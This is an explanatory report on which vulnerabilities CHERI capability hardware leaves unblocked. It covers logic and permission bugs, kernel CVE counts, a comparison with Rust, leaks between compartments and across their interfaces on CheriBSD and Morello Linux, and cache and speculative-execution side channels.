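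Replacing hybrid applications will probably take longer. *Biting the CHERI bullet* (2025) notes that defence systems often run the same software and hardware for decades. Some complete services already run as pure-capability code, including the University of Cambridge's CHERI website, which uses nginx on a Morello machine. But an undated CheriBSD poster lists more than 26,000 prebuilt packages without memory safety and just over 10,000 with it. A user who installs Chromium from the standard hybrid package has a protected kernel and desktop, but the browser, which handles untrusted web pages, still relies largely on plain pointers.

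## Logic, authorization and denial-of-service bugs

Even if every program on a machine were pure-capability code with exact bounds and revocation, attackers could still exploit bugs in which a program uses its pointers correctly but does the wrong thing. For example, a server might delete a file for a user who has no right to delete it. Every pointer it uses is valid and every access stays inside its object, so the processor has no violation to detect.

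### One missing test

CVE-2020-25284 is a bug of this kind in Linux. The kernel's rbd driver lets a computer use storage on a cluster of servers as if it were a local disk. An administrator adds or removes one of these virtual disks by writing to a control file, and only the root user may write to that file.

Linux also divides root's power into separate privileges, called "capabilities" (unrelated to CHERI's), that a process can give up. One of these, CAP_SYS_ADMIN, covers administrative tasks such as mounting file systems. A service that must run as root can drop these privileges when it starts, so that an attacker who takes it over gains less.

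The rbd driver never checked for CAP_SYS_ADMIN. It relied entirely on the control files' permissions, as Ilya Dryomov explained in the message accompanying his fix, which Kroah-Hartman circulated (*rbd*, 2020). A root process passed the permission check even after giving up all its privileges, and some processes in containers could pass it too.

On a CHERI kernel, the attack would go like this:

1. The process asks to write a disk's number to the control file. The kernel checks the file's permissions, which allow root to write.
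2. The kernel reads the text from the process's memory, through a valid capability and within its bounds.
3. The driver converts the text to a number, finds its own record of that disk and removes the disk.

The fix is the same two lines in four of the driver's functions:

```c
if (!capable(CAP_SYS_ADMIN))
    return -EPERM;
```

These lines make the driver refuse an unauthorised request before it touches the disk. Without them, it performs exactly the same loads and stores as it would for an authorised administrator. A capability determines which memory an instruction may reach, but the rule broken here governs who may remove a disk, and no pointer in the driver contains that information.

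Li and colleagues describe a similar bug in Linux's driver for iSCSI, a protocol for using disks over a network. The driver lacked the same privilege check, so an ordinary user could end anyone's iSCSI session (CVE-2021-27363).

### A race out of a jail

A FreeBSD jail confines a process so that it has very little power over the rest of the system, even if it runs as the superuser. CVE-2020-25584 let a jailed process escape. FreeBSD (2021) attributes the bug to a race between remounting a file system and looking up "..", the name for a parent directory. The kernel has to stop a jailed process from following ".." above the top of its jail, but a process that remounted a file system at the right moment could get past that point and then read and write every file on the machine.

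The attacker needed superuser rights inside a jail that the administrator had allowed to mount file systems, which FreeBSD forbids by default. *CVE-2020-25584* (2021), an entry in the database of INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates the bug's severity at 7.5 out of 10.

Li and colleagues describe this bug as a missing permission check, but FreeBSD's advisory, which gives a different cause, is the better authority. CHERI does not prevent the bug under either explanation, because the kernel reads its own records through valid pointers and incorrectly determines which directories the process may enter.

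CHERI stops races that end in a bad memory access. In CVE-2022-23085, FreeBSD's network code measures a user's data and then copies it, and an attacker can swap in a smaller buffer between the two steps. CHERI raises a bounds fault when the copy runs past the end of the new buffer. Of the 68 races in Li and colleagues' sample, CHERI would block 55 if the kernel had revocation, mostly because 47 of them end in a use after free. Nine of the remaining 13 hang the processor, two cause a panic (a deliberate halt of the kernel) and two break some other rule of the system.

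### Injection, authentication and arithmetic

In an injection attack, a program treats part of an attacker's text as an instruction. For example, a program may search a database by inserting a customer's name into a text command. If the "name" contains punctuation that ends the name and starts a new instruction, the database will run that instruction too. CHERI doesn't stop this because the text fits its buffer and the program never uses it as a pointer. The hardware's tags distinguish pointers from other data, but they can't show whether text came from the programmer or an attacker.

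The simplest authentication flaw is a server that performs a sensitive operation without requiring a password. A program can also mistake an error for a success. Li and colleagues give an example from a Linux storage driver, CVE-2023-23001, though it involves a power supply rather than a login. The driver requests access to a voltage regulator and, if the request fails, receives an error number in the form of a pointer. The driver checked only for a null pointer, so it treated the error as a success and set a flag recording that it could control the power supply. CHERI would stop the driver from using the invalid pointer, but not from setting the flag. A login routine that treated a failure to check the password as a correct password would have the same flaw, and it might never use a bad pointer that CHERI could catch.

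CHERI blocks some effects of integer overflow but not others. Suppose a shop's software stores prices in pence as 32-bit numbers, and a customer orders 65,536 items at 65,536 pence each. The total is 2^32, one more than the largest number that fits, so it wraps round to zero and the customer pays nothing. CHERI does not detect the wrong price. If the program instead used that zero as the size of a buffer and began to fill it, the first write past the end would cause a fault.

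Li and colleagues found 14 vulnerabilities caused by integer overflow. Eleven led to an access outside an object, which CHERI would block. They counted the other three as unblocked, including CVE-2023-3107, where FreeBSD miscalculates the payload length of a reassembled IPv6 packet and passes the wrong value deep into the kernel.

### Designs that refuse by default

Software can use capabilities to make a forgotten permission check less dangerous. CHERIoT (2026), written by the developers of the embedded variant, explains how as it goes through the research organisation MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses of 2025. Missing authorisation is fourth on the list.

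In CHERIoT's operating system, code that requests an operation must present a capability for it. To connect to a server, for example, it needs a capability that names that server. If the developer forgets to grant one, the connection fails, and somebody will probably notice during testing. In the rbd driver, by contrast, a forgotten check left an operation open to processes that should not have had access to it. A CHERIoT component can still misuse authority that it legitimately holds, which is the confused-deputy problem.

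CHERIoT's developers sort the 25 weaknesses as follows:

| Verdict | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Recompiling for CHERIoT is enough | 6 | Buffer overflows, use after free |
| CHERIoT's software design helps | 5 | Missing authorisation, path traversal, unlimited use of resources |
| Not mitigated | 6 | Incorrect access control in applications |
| Unlikely on embedded devices | 8 | SQL injection, command injection, unrestricted file uploads |

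This score would be much worse for a web server, where the eight "unlikely" weaknesses are common. Fourteen of the 25 weaknesses would then be outside CHERI's protection, and five more would depend on how developers designed the software. The promised protection against path traversal, in which an attacker reaches files outside the intended directory, has also not been demonstrated, because CHERIoT does not yet ship a file system.

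*Biting the CHERI bullet*, the British defence study, reached a similar conclusion from a different list of weaknesses, judging that CHERI mitigates only two of the top ten by default. It warned that decision makers may not realise CHERI can't prevent attacks based on flawed logic or improper access control.

### When the crash is the harm

When a program fails a capability check on CheriBSD, the kernel sends it a SIGPROT signal, which normally ends the program unless the developer has written a handler. A capability fault in the kernel may crash the whole machine. Teams in the defence study saw CheriBSD drivers crash the kernel because existing FreeBSD bugs caused unhandled capability faults.

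A crash is usually better than letting an attacker run code. On a web server, an attacker who would have run code only crashes a worker process, and the server starts another. But the attacker can crash the new process by sending the same request again. Microsoft describes denial of service as the main remaining use for many of the bugs that CHERI makes otherwise unexploitable.

For some systems, a crash is as bad as anything else an attacker could do. One team in the defence study ported flight-control components for drones. Stopping such a program in mid-air would do far more damage than a buffer overflow that changed an unimportant byte. The study warns that CHERI's faults could themselves be a safety hazard. One team pointed out that, even without an attacker, an unexpected operating condition could make software exceed the bounds of its sandbox and trigger an exception. The team considered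 this a design error that testing should have found, but recovery from it would still need careful planning.

Recovering from this kind of fault is difficult. According to Microsoft, error-handling code for it has caused so many vulnerabilities that killing the component is probably the only safe response. CHERIoT's developers are more optimistic because their system can abandon the call into the faulty compartment and return control to the caller while the rest of the device keeps running. Small components that restart quickly limit the damage, but an attacker can still trigger the same fault repeatedly until someone fixes the bug.

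Many denial-of-service attacks never cause a fault. In CVE-2018-6918, FreeBSD reads a series of options in a network packet and uses each option's length to find the next. In some cases the length comes out as zero, so the kernel reads the same option forever, and every read is within bounds. Other bugs let an attacker use up memory, for example because the kernel sets no limit on how much a request may allocate. CHERIoT deals with this through quotas. A component needs a capability to allocate memory, and that capability includes a maximum amount.

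### The count for 439 kernel vulnerabilities

Li and colleagues at the University of Utah provide the best evidence on how many bugs remain. They estimate that CHERI would block 61% of 439 kernel vulnerabilities with revocation and 35% without it, but these figures depend a lot on how they chose and classified the bugs.

The sample includes 101 FreeBSD vulnerabilities from 11 years and 338 from Linux. The researchers drew 100 of the Linux vulnerabilities at random from 2025 and reused 234 device-driver vulnerabilities from an earlier study of the Rust programming language. These add up to 334, and the paper does not explain the other four. At least two people examined each vulnerability and recorded its cause (such as a logic error) and its manifestation (such as an out-of-bounds access). The manifestation mostly determines whether CHERI is judged to mitigate the vulnerability.

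With revocation, 172 vulnerabilities remain unblocked:

| Type of failure | Manifestations | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Broken rules | 36 access-control violations, 28 other violations of intended behaviour | 64 |
| Loss of availability | 24 resource leaks, 24 failures to release the processor, 14 exceptions or panics | 62 |
| Misused memory | 31 uninitialised reads, 14 double frees | 45 |
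| Hijacked control flow | The FreeBSD network driver that trusts a user's structure | 1 |
| **Total with revocation** | | **172** |
| Additional without revocation | Uses after free | 113 |
| **Total without revocation** | | **285** |

CheriBSD's kernel has no revocation, so the larger total describes its present state. (One passage in the paper puts the number blocked with revocation at 264, but the tables add up to 267.)

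Some of the 28 "other violations" could also count as availability bugs. In CVE-2024-39281, for example, the kernel fails to limit an allocation, which an attacker would use to exhaust memory. The figure of 62 for availability is therefore probably too low.

A search for missing permission checks would also find only some of the access-control violations. Li and colleagues attribute 18 of the 36 violations to errors in security and permission checks, 11 to general logic errors, 3 to poor input validation, 3 to flawed specifications, and 1 to the type confusion in Linux's tap driver that assigns the wrong user ID.

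A bug counted as "blocked" may also still crash the system. Li and colleagues count all 60 invalid pointer dereferences as blocked, and the most common kind involves a null pointer. A driver might ask for memory, fail to notice that it received none, and use the null pointer anyway. On a conventional machine this usually causes a page fault and often a kernel crash. On CHERI it causes a capability fault, which may well crash the kernel too. CHERI does rule out the rarer cases where address zero holds something valuable, but it may not stop an attacker who only wants a crash. If those 60 are not counted as blocked, CHERI would block 94 of the 439 (21%) without revocation and 207 (47%) with it.

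The two operating systems also give very different results:

| | FreeBSD | Linux |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities in the sample | 101 | 338 |
| Unblocked with revocation | 57 (56%) | 115 (34%) |
| Unblocked without revocation | 74 (73%) | 211 (62%) |
| Access-control violations | 26 (26%) | 10 (3%) |

The difference is better explained by sampling than by FreeBSD's programmers being so much worse at permission checks. Most of the Linux vulnerabilities come from drivers, which contain fewer such checks. Linux also issues CVE numbers far more freely. Epoch AI (2026) notes that Linux began assigning its own in February 2024 and has since given them to thousands of bug fixes backported to older versions. FreeBSD's 101 CVEs in 11 years suggest a much stricter selection. For CheriBSD, the FreeBSD column is arguably more relevant, though the sample is small.

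### The same bugs under Rust

Rust prevents many memory errors by checking how a program uses its data before the program runs. Comparing it with CHERI helps separate the limits of hardware checks from those of memory safety in general. Li and colleagues compared the two on the 234 driver vulnerabilities. Rust would leave 36 unblocked, CHERI with revocation would leave 68, and CHERI without revocation would leave 145.

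| Manifestation | Total | Unblocked by CHERI with revocation | Unblocked by Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-bounds access or use after free | 126 | 0 | 6 |
| Invalid pointer dereference | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Uninitialised read or double free | 24 | 24 | 7 |
| Resource leak, hang or panic | 32 | 32 | 13 |
| Access-control or other rule violation | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| **All** | **234** | **68** | **36** |

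Rust's advantage over CHERI comes almost entirely from memory management and availability. Rust tracks which part of a program owns each object, so it would have prevented all 14 resource leaks and 12 of the 13 double frees. It does barely better than CHERI on logic and authorization bugs. Seven of the 234 vulnerabilities came from missing or incorrect permission checks, and neither Rust nor CHERI would have prevented any of them. Rust would prevent only one access-control violation, the one in the tap driver, which is really a type confusion.

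CHERI does better than Rust on six memory errors. In CVE-2021-38204, for example, a USB driver keeps using stored information about a device after someone has unplugged it. Li and colleagues think the same mistake could survive in Rust, because the driver would need code that the compiler can't fully check. With revocation, CHERI would invalidate the old pointer. Rust's other 30 failures are all of types that CHERI doesn't block, so by these counts a Rust kernel on CHERI hardware would still have 30 of the 234 vulnerabilities.

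The comparison somewhat overstates Rust's protection. It counts all four integer overflows as blocked, although developers often turn off the relevant checks in release builds. It also counts a division by zero as mitigated because Rust panics predictably, but a panic in a kernel is still a denial of service. Rust's protection also requires rewriting the code, while CheriBSD's developers needed about seven months to make the core kernel pure-capability.

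### Microsoft's and Codasip's figures

Microsoft's analysis found that CHERI would not block about a third of the company's 2019 cases. That figure and the Utah study's 39% measure different things. Joly and Amar assessed only memory-safety vulnerabilities for Microsoft, so their figures exclude missing permission checks.

Microsoft's percentages also depend on which other protections accompany CHERI. Its later blog post gives about 43% for CHERI combined with existing mitigations, rising to almost 70% with temporal safety on the heap. This fits the breakdown in *Mon CHÉRI* if the existing mitigations include filling new memory with zeros. Adding 12 points for uninitialised reads to the default 31% gives 43%, and adding 24 points for revocation gives 67%. The blog post describes these figures as shares of the "vulnerabilities" that Microsoft received, without specifying "memory safety", so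 readers could easily mistake them for shares of all vulnerabilities.

By a widely quoted Microsoft estimate, about 70% of vulnerabilities involve memory safety. If that held for the 2019 cases, CHERI and the other measures would have stopped about 47% of all vulnerabilities (67% of 70%) and left 53%. The 47% figure is rough, but it is closer than 67% to what most people would understand by "the vulnerabilities CHERI stops".

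Codasip's study, *A new analysis of CVE vulnerabilites* (Shaw, 2026), covered a much larger set of more than 314,000 published CVEs. Many records don't state the type of weakness, so Shaw's team used a language model to predict it from the description. This worked well when the description was clear, but the model occasionally invented a category, such as a weakness number 27001. Shaw concludes that memory-safety bugs are a growing threat and that CHERI needs better temporal safety. Because Codasip sells CHERI processors, its admission about temporal safety is more credible than its endorsement of CHERI. The admission also agrees with the Utah study.

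However, a larger analysis of this kind is no more precise about CHERI. You can't tell from a category such as "use after free" whether the bug was on the heap or the stack, or whether the program used the old pointer before the next revocation sweep. Li and colleagues read each of their 439 cases and still described the jail escape differently from how FreeBSD did.

### Why counts do not measure risk

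Counting vulnerabilities gives a bug that exposes every file on a machine the same weight as one that slowly leaks memory. Li and colleagues argue that CHERI blocks the most severe kernel vulnerabilities, those that let an attacker read or write memory and so gain higher privileges. If so, the 61% figure understates CHERI's benefit. But the jail escape also gave full access to the file system, without any memory corruption.

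Attackers also combine bugs. Shaw describes an attack on iPhones that used a chain of vulnerabilities, and says CHERI would have stopped it at the first exploit. Blocking one necessary step can defeat the whole attack, so CHERI could stop a much higher share of attacks than of bugs. The attack can still succeed if the attacker has a substitute for the blocked step, such as a logic bug.

Attackers exploit very few vulnerabilities. The security company Root Evidence (2026) found confirmed exploitation for 3,769 of 253,912 CVEs from 2018 to July 2026, or 1.48%. At that rate, attackers would have exploited six or seven of the 439 kernel vulnerabilities. Anywhere from none to all of those could be among the 172 that CHERI leaves open.

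A study of kernels is a poor guide to what attackers do overall. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) reports that content management systems, the software behind many websites, accounted for 163 of the known exploited vulnerabilities recorded in the first half of the year, about a third of the total, while operating systems accounted for 44. SecurityBrief UK, describing an analysis of the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, lists injection flaws, memory-safety errors, missing authentication checks and path traversal as recurring problems in real compromises.

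Past counts also depend on what people were looking for and which tools they had. Memory errors often crash a program, so automated testing finds them easily. A missing permission check produces no crash, and a tool can detect it only with some information about the intended rule. The number of reports can change suddenly when tools improve. Epoch AI shows a large jump around April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company said could find vulnerabilities on its own.

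All these bugs date from a time when attackers could usually rely on memory corruption. If CHERI makes memory corruption harder to exploit, attackers have more reason to look for missing checks and wrong decisions, which will then make up a larger share of future bug counts.

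## Compromise inside a compartment and across its interfaces

An attacker who exploits one of these remaining bugs may take control of part of a program. Compartments are meant to limit the damage to what that part's capabilities can reach, directly or through other capabilities (timing leaks are a separate problem).

CheriBSD can divide existing programs in this way by giving each library its own compartment. CheriBSD's *Library compartmentalization* explains that the runtime linker limits each library to the functions and variables that its file declares, and that calls between libraries pass through code that switches compartments. *Efficient linkage-based compartmentalization on CHERI*, by Gao, Baldwin and colleagues, reports more than 500 compartments in a single process for large programs such as Chromium, while Intel's memory protection keys support at most 16. The feature is off by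 default, but an administrator can turn it on for one program or for the whole system.

### Following pointers out of a compartment

Suppose a web server passes each request to a library that formats text:

```c
struct server  { long port;  char *key; };
struct request { char *text; long length; struct server *srv; };

void format(struct request *r);   /* runs in the library's compartment */
```

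The library needs only the text and its length. The pointer `r` covers only the 48 bytes of the request. But an attacker who controls the library can load `srv` from the request, load `key` from the server record, and read the server's private key. All three pointers are genuine and every access is within bounds, so the hardware allows it.

Making `r` read-only doesn't help much, because each pointer has its own permissions. The library could no longer change the request's three fields, but it could still load `srv` and write to the server record through it. If all the original pointers allow writing, the server's options compare as follows:

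| What the server passes | What the library can read | What the library can change |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer to the request | Everything, including the key | Everything, including the key |
| Read-only pointer to the request | Everything, including the key | Everything except the request's own fields |
| Deeply read-only pointer to the request | Everything, including the key | Nothing |
| Read-only pointer to the text, plus the length | The text | Nothing |

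CHERIoT, the embedded variant of CHERI, adds the deeply read-only pointer. *CHERIoT RTOS* (Amar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a permission whose removal makes every pointer loaded through a capability read-only too. Removing another permission stops the called code from keeping any of those pointers after it returns. The called code can still read the key with both permissions removed, so to hide the key the server has to give that code access to less memory.

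### What the attacker keeps

A compartment doesn't protect its contents from its own bugs. An attacker who takes over a login-form parser can read the passwords it handles and send them out through any network connection the parser has open. The attacker can also call any function the parser was allowed to call. For example, an attacker who hijacks a component with the right to request signatures from a signing service can get their own documents signed without learning the key.

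*Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software* (Lefeuvre, Bădoiu and colleagues, 2022) describes a real example in sudo, a Unix program that lets authorised users run commands as the administrator. Sudo's password check read and changed the ninth byte of the password, even if the password was too short to have one. Moving the authentication code into its own compartment would not have fixed this, because the bug and the password would both have been inside it.

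System calls can also bypass the isolation. CheriBSD's manual page *compartmentalization, c18n* warns that a compartment able to call open() can open arbitrary files, so code that can't read a key in memory might read it from disk. The manual recommends denying compartments most such functions and auditing the remaining uses.

Smaller compartments leave the attacker with less access. Gao and colleagues support custom policies that divide a single library further, which could separate the login parser from the code that stores passwords. But some component has to receive each password first, and a bug there would still expose it.

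### Attacks across an interface

When developers draw a boundary through an existing program, calls between parts that used to trust each other become possible attacks. Suppose a signing service offers this function:

```c
int sign(int key_number, char *message);
```

The service holds four keys in a table. The website component is supposed to use key 0, while key 3 signs software updates. An attacker who hijacks the website component asks the service to sign a malicious update with key 3. The service signs it because 3 is a valid index into the table and the service has a valid capability to the key. The service is a confused deputy, because it has the right to use key 3 but never checked whether its caller had that right.

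With capabilities, the service could instead give each component a sealed pointer to its own key and require that pointer with every request. The website component could then not refer to key 3, because it can't forge a pointer to that key.

Lefeuvre's team used a tool called ConfFuzz to measure how common interface bugs are. They ran ordinary programs, corrupted the data that crossed a possible compartment boundary, including function arguments, return values and shared memory, and looked for crashes on the other side. They found 629 distinct bugs in 39 scenarios involving 25 applications, and only three scenarios had none. Of the 629 bugs, 379 let an untrusted component attack the code that used it, and 250 let the rest of a program attack a component meant to be protected.

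The number of functions in an interface did not predict the number of bugs. The Apache web server's interface to its Markdown module has only one function, but it had 71 bugs, because the server passes the module a structure with more than 75 fields. Over 60% of those fields are pointers, and some lead to memory pools and data about the server, like `srv` in the earlier example. Moving the boundary to the Markdown library inside the module reduced the number of bugs found to about a fifth. In the scenarios without bugs, data went only one way. For instance, the Unix program su sends log entries to a library and uses nothing that comes back.

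An attacker may also reach components that the hijacked one never calls. The download tool curl, for example, passed a corrupted pointer and length from its HTTP/2 library to its encryption library. In about a third of the scenarios with an untrusted component, that component crashed more than one victim.

Lefeuvre and colleagues sort interface vulnerabilities into eight types, and judge that CHERI helps with three:

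| Type | Example | Does CHERI help? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked addresses | Unused padding contains an old pointer | No |
| Leaked data | A shared structure contains a password | No |
| Corrupted pointer | The caller supplies a false address | Yes, after porting |
| Corrupted size or index | The caller supplies a length that is too large | Yes, after porting |
| Other corrupted values | The caller supplies false settings | Partly |
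| Calls in the wrong order | The caller uses a service before setting it up | No |
| Corrupted locks | The caller damages a lock that both sides use | No |
| Change after a check | The caller alters shared data once the service has approved it | No |

The second "yes" is too generous for the signing service, since key number 3 is a perfectly valid index.

The researchers also extracted secret keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, under both of the usual ways of isolating it. One attack exploited an encryption function that accepted any address as its input. The caller could pass it the secret key's address and have it encrypt the key with another key that the caller already knew. On CHERI, the caller would need a valid capability to the secret key, not just its address.

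In another attack, the caller put function pointers of its choice in a structure, and OpenSSL called them with its own privileges. CHERI does not prevent this if the pointers are genuine. To address it, CheriBSD routes function pointers through the switching code, so that each function runs with the rights of its own compartment. CheriBSD 26.07 made this compulsory for compartmentalised programs, but according to the manual, it doesn't cover some function pointers created by assembly code.

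ConfFuzz ran on conventional processors, so its count of 629 bugs does not show how many would remain on CHERI. Many involve a bad pointer or length that CHERI would turn into a fault. But ConfFuzz probably also missed many bugs, because it did not look for leaked data or for data changed after a check, and it often exercised only a small part of an interface. Nobody seems to have repeated the study on CHERI hardware.

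### Malicious libraries on Morello Linux and CheriBSD

The best evidence on CHERI itself comes from *A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux*, published in January 2026. The researchers put malicious code in a library and tried to reach data belonging to the main program. Their basic method was to start with one capability, search the memory it covered for others, then search the memory those covered, and so on. If a compartment is properly isolated, this search never leaves it.

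They found four ways out. All four worked on Morello Linux, which has no built-in separation between libraries beyond the capabilities themselves, and two still worked on CheriBSD with its protections turned on:

| Source of the capability | Morello Linux | CheriBSD | Proposed fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left on the stack by earlier calls | Worked | Stopped by a separate stack for each library | Separate stacks |
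| Inside a record returned by the runtime linker | Worked | Worked | Seal the pointer to the record |
| Left in heap memory that another component freed | Worked | Worked | Clear freed memory, or give untrusted code its own allocator |
| A pointer kept after freeing memory, used once the program had reused that memory | Worked | Stopped by revocation | Revocation |

On Morello Linux, the researchers attacked a sample program that protected a secret by sealing the pointer to it. The capability needed to unseal the pointer was still on the stack from an earlier call, where the malicious library found it and used it to read the secret. The two heap attacks failed against this program because it kept neither the secret nor the unsealing capability on the heap.

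The linker attack was the most powerful on CheriBSD. A program can call dlopen() to load a library at run time, and receives a handle for later requests. The handle was an ordinary pointer to the linker's internal record of the library. That record contained a capability to the whole library and links to the records of all the others, so one call gave the attacker a route to every loaded library and the main program.

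The researchers used this to steal a private key that the main program had generated with OpenSSL. The program's own pointer to the key covered only 896 bytes, but the search found 75 capabilities through the threading library, including one that covered a 2 MiB region of the heap containing a copy of the key. A real attack might be harder, because the researchers already knew roughly where to look and the key was stored as text with a recognisable heading. Still, the compartment had failed once the library obtained that capability, however hard the key was to find.

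The proposed fixes have drawbacks. If the linker seals its handles, it has to unseal them on every use and keep the unsealing capability out of reach, which the Morello sample program did not do. Clearing memory takes time, and separate allocators use more memory.

CheriBSD still needs sealed handles and the clearing of freed memory, but doesn't seem to have adopted either. The release notes for version 26.07 (July 2026) mention neither fix, and describe library compartmentalisation as "neither complete nor intended to be secure". CheriBSD's undated manual page lists access to the linker's data through dlopen() as a known issue for a future release.

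The manual lists other gaps. Any compartment can access another compartment's thread-local variables (variables of which each thread has its own copy). Signal handlers, which run when the system interrupts a program, can read and change the interrupted code's registers, even when that code belongs to another compartment. The July release prepares for separating thread-local variables but leaves the separation itself to a later version. Despite these gaps, the CHERI Alliance plans to submit library compartmentalisation to standard FreeBSD between October 2026 and February 2027.

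CheriBSD doesn't claim to confine libraries that were written to be malicious. Its threat model trusts the compiler and package manager, and assumes that a library is benign until an attacker exploits a bug in it. The model assumes the attacker can then run arbitrary code, so they could use the linker and heap attacks just as well if the library has access to the functions involved. Whether the library was malicious from the start matters more for what it is allowed to call, because someone who writes a malicious library can declare any functions they want, while an attacker who hijacks a benign one gets only those it already declared.

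### What 15 defence teams found

Developers can also add weaknesses of their own when they adapt software to CHERI. *Biting the CHERI bullet*, the 2025 British defence study, followed 15 teams from industry and universities for up to 12 months as they ported software to Morello boards. The projects included drone components, vehicle software, a web stack and an operating system kernel. A researcher at the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory then coded the teams' final reports by theme and identified five ways in which CHERI could enlarge a system's attack surface:

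- *State leaks.* Shared objects can carry information into a library's compartment, particularly when C++ classes cross the boundary.
- *Memory leaks.* Developers can mismanage the memory used to set up compartments.
- *Use after free.* A program can reuse an old pointer whose capability is still valid.
- *Unsafe defaults.* The compiler's default settings give up some protection for compatibility.
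- *Unstable tools.* Developers may make insecure changes just to keep a program running. One team could not tell whether a linking problem was a bug to work around or a deliberate security feature.

One person drew these potential vulnerabilities from the teams' accounts, and the study doesn't demonstrate any attacks. No team had set out specifically to make its product secure, and most tested only whether the software worked. The third item is partly out of date, since CheriBSD now has revocation for ordinary programs.

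The most useful finding here is probably that developers struggled to understand compartments. Teams couldn't find adequate instructions, and people at a community meeting had no shared definition of the term. One team loaded a library at runtime because some sample code did so, without seeing the benefit. Programs normally do this with dlopen(), the function behind CheriBSD's linker leak.

### Auditing the connections

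CHERIoT's operating system is designed to make compartment boundaries easier to check. All compartments are fixed when the device's software is built, and each has a table of everything outside it that it may use. When the device starts, this table is the only part of the compartment that can contain pointers to outside memory. The build tools collect the tables into a report that another program can check against a policy without all the source code. One example policy from Amar and colleagues requires that exactly one compartment can call the network interface.

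The backdoor in liblzma, a compression library that OpenSSH used on some Linux systems, ran code during dynamic linking and replaced a function in OpenSSL. CHERIoT has no dynamic linking, so that route doesn't exist. If the library had instead tried to use the network, the new connection would have appeared in CHERIoT's audit report before the device shipped.

The report lists which functions a compartment may call, but not how it will use them. If a component already needs network access for legitimate work, a malicious update that sends out stolen data through the same functions will produce the same report.

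CHERIoT also avoids the heap leak found on CheriBSD, because its allocator clears memory when a program frees it. Components that manage their own memory can still leak old contents. To counter attacks through arguments, CHERIoT provides functions that check a pointer's length and permissions, and a way to stop a caller from freeing an object while another compartment is using it. The receiving code generally has to copy shared data before checking it, to protect against later changes.

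Developers still have to write most of these checks, and the amount of work depends on the original design. The team wrote 1,700 lines to wrap a network stack of about 25,000 lines, and 624 lines to wrap an encryption library of about 30,000. A 60,000-line security component needed only one annotation for isolation, because its designers had assumed that callers might be hostile.

Isolation between compartments depends on the switcher, about 355 instructions that handle every move between them. Microsoft's *First steps in CHERIoT Security Research* describes an experiment that deliberately removed the check for whether the switcher's private stack was full. A compartment could then make nested calls until the switcher faulted, and the system passed a copy of the switcher's registers to that compartment's error handler. Those registers contained a capability that gave access to the code and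 data of other compartments. The released version has the check, and the switcher is small enough that auditing it by hand is at least practical.

### Recovery after a trap

CHERIoT can return control to the caller after a fault, and it also lets a developer add an error handler that repairs the problem or restarts the compartment. To restart it, the handler keeps new threads out, removes those already inside, frees the compartment's heap memory and restores its global variables.

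After a capability fault, CheriBSD normally ends the whole process, which also disconnects a server's other users. *Secure Rewind and Discard on Arm Morello* (Ruchlejmer, 2024) presents a library that returns the program to a checkpoint instead. The program sets the checkpoint before it runs risky code and gives that code a separate heap. If the code causes a capability fault, the program discards the heap and continues from the checkpoint.

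Ruchlejmer applied this recovery mechanism to the functions in nginx that parse HTTP requests. After a fault, nginx closes the attacker's connection and keeps the others open. In a single-core test with empty files, throughput was 2.22% lower than for ordinary nginx. About half a percentage point of that came from the recovery mechanism, and the rest came from pure-capability code and a different memory allocator. The results with four cores were unreliable because the test could not keep all the cores busy.

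The method relies on CHERI stopping a bad access before it does any damage, as it does when a write goes past the end of an object's bounds. But the longer cookie in the nginx example overwrote several fields before it caused a fault. If the structure was outside the discarded heap, returning to a checkpoint would not undo those writes, and the server could continue with the attacker's values.

Recovery doesn't stop an attacker from triggering the same fault repeatedly. Amar and colleagues acknowledge that a mistake in an error handler could leave the compartment in a bad state that the attacker could exploit. Recovery also begins only after a fault, so it would not stop the hijacked website component from asking for a signature with the wrong key.

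## Side channels, speculative execution and hardware faults

A compartment limits the memory its code can read, but that code can still measure how long operations take. Programs on the same processor share its caches and other internal parts, so one program's activity can affect another's speed. If that activity depends on a secret, an attacker may be able to work out the secret from timing alone.

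### A leak through the cache

Suppose a login service and an untrusted library run in separate compartments, and both may read a public table of 16 entries. The service holds a secret number from 0 to 15 and, during a calculation, reads the table entry at that index.

The processor keeps recently used memory in a cache, a small, fast store that it fills in blocks, typically of 64 bytes. Suppose each table entry takes up exactly one block. An attacker who controls the library can then find the secret in three steps:

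1. The library clears the table from the cache.
2. It calls the service, which reads one entry and so brings that entry back into the cache.
3. It reads all 16 entries itself and times each read. Fifteen come from main memory and take perhaps 200 clock cycles each. Entry 11 comes from the cache and takes 10, so the secret is 11.

The service read its own secret and a public table, and the library read only the public table. All the pointers had valid tags and correct bounds, so CHERI allowed every read.

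The usual defence is constant-time programming, which means writing code whose branches and memory addresses don't depend on secrets. The service could read all 16 entries every time and use arithmetic to keep the one it needs. The cache would then look the same for every secret, but each lookup would take 16 reads instead of one.

CHERI doesn't check whether developers have written constant-time code, and a standard capability can't mark the data it points to as secret. *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (2026) notes that CHERI does not directly address side channels, and that without extensions it "appears less suited for constant-time programming".

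### Wrong guesses that leave traces

Processors also leak secrets through transient execution, in which they execute instructions and later discard the results. When a processor reaches a branch before the branch condition has been computed, it predicts which way the program will go and continues along that path. If the prediction was wrong, the processor restores the registers and memory to their earlier state but not the cache, so the discarded instructions can leave a trace there.

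For example, a function might check that an index is below 16, read that position in a 16-byte array, and use the byte it finds to choose a table entry. The attacker first calls the function many times with valid indexes, which trains the processor to predict that the check will pass. The attacker then asks for position 40, where another part of the program keeps a secret. The processor predicts that the check will pass, so it reads the secret byte and loads the matching table entry. It undoes both reads when the check fails, but the entry stays in the cache, and the attacker can find it by timing as before. This attack is called Spectre-PHT, after the pattern history table that processors use to predict branches.

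CHERI could stop this read, because a pointer to the array would have bounds of 16 bytes and position 40 lies outside them, but only if the processor checks the bounds before it fetches the byte. CHERI's guarantees, like the proof about Morello's instruction set, concern the results of completed instructions, so a processor could fetch the byte first and raise the fault later without violating them. After a wrong guess, the read never completes, so the processor never raises the fault.

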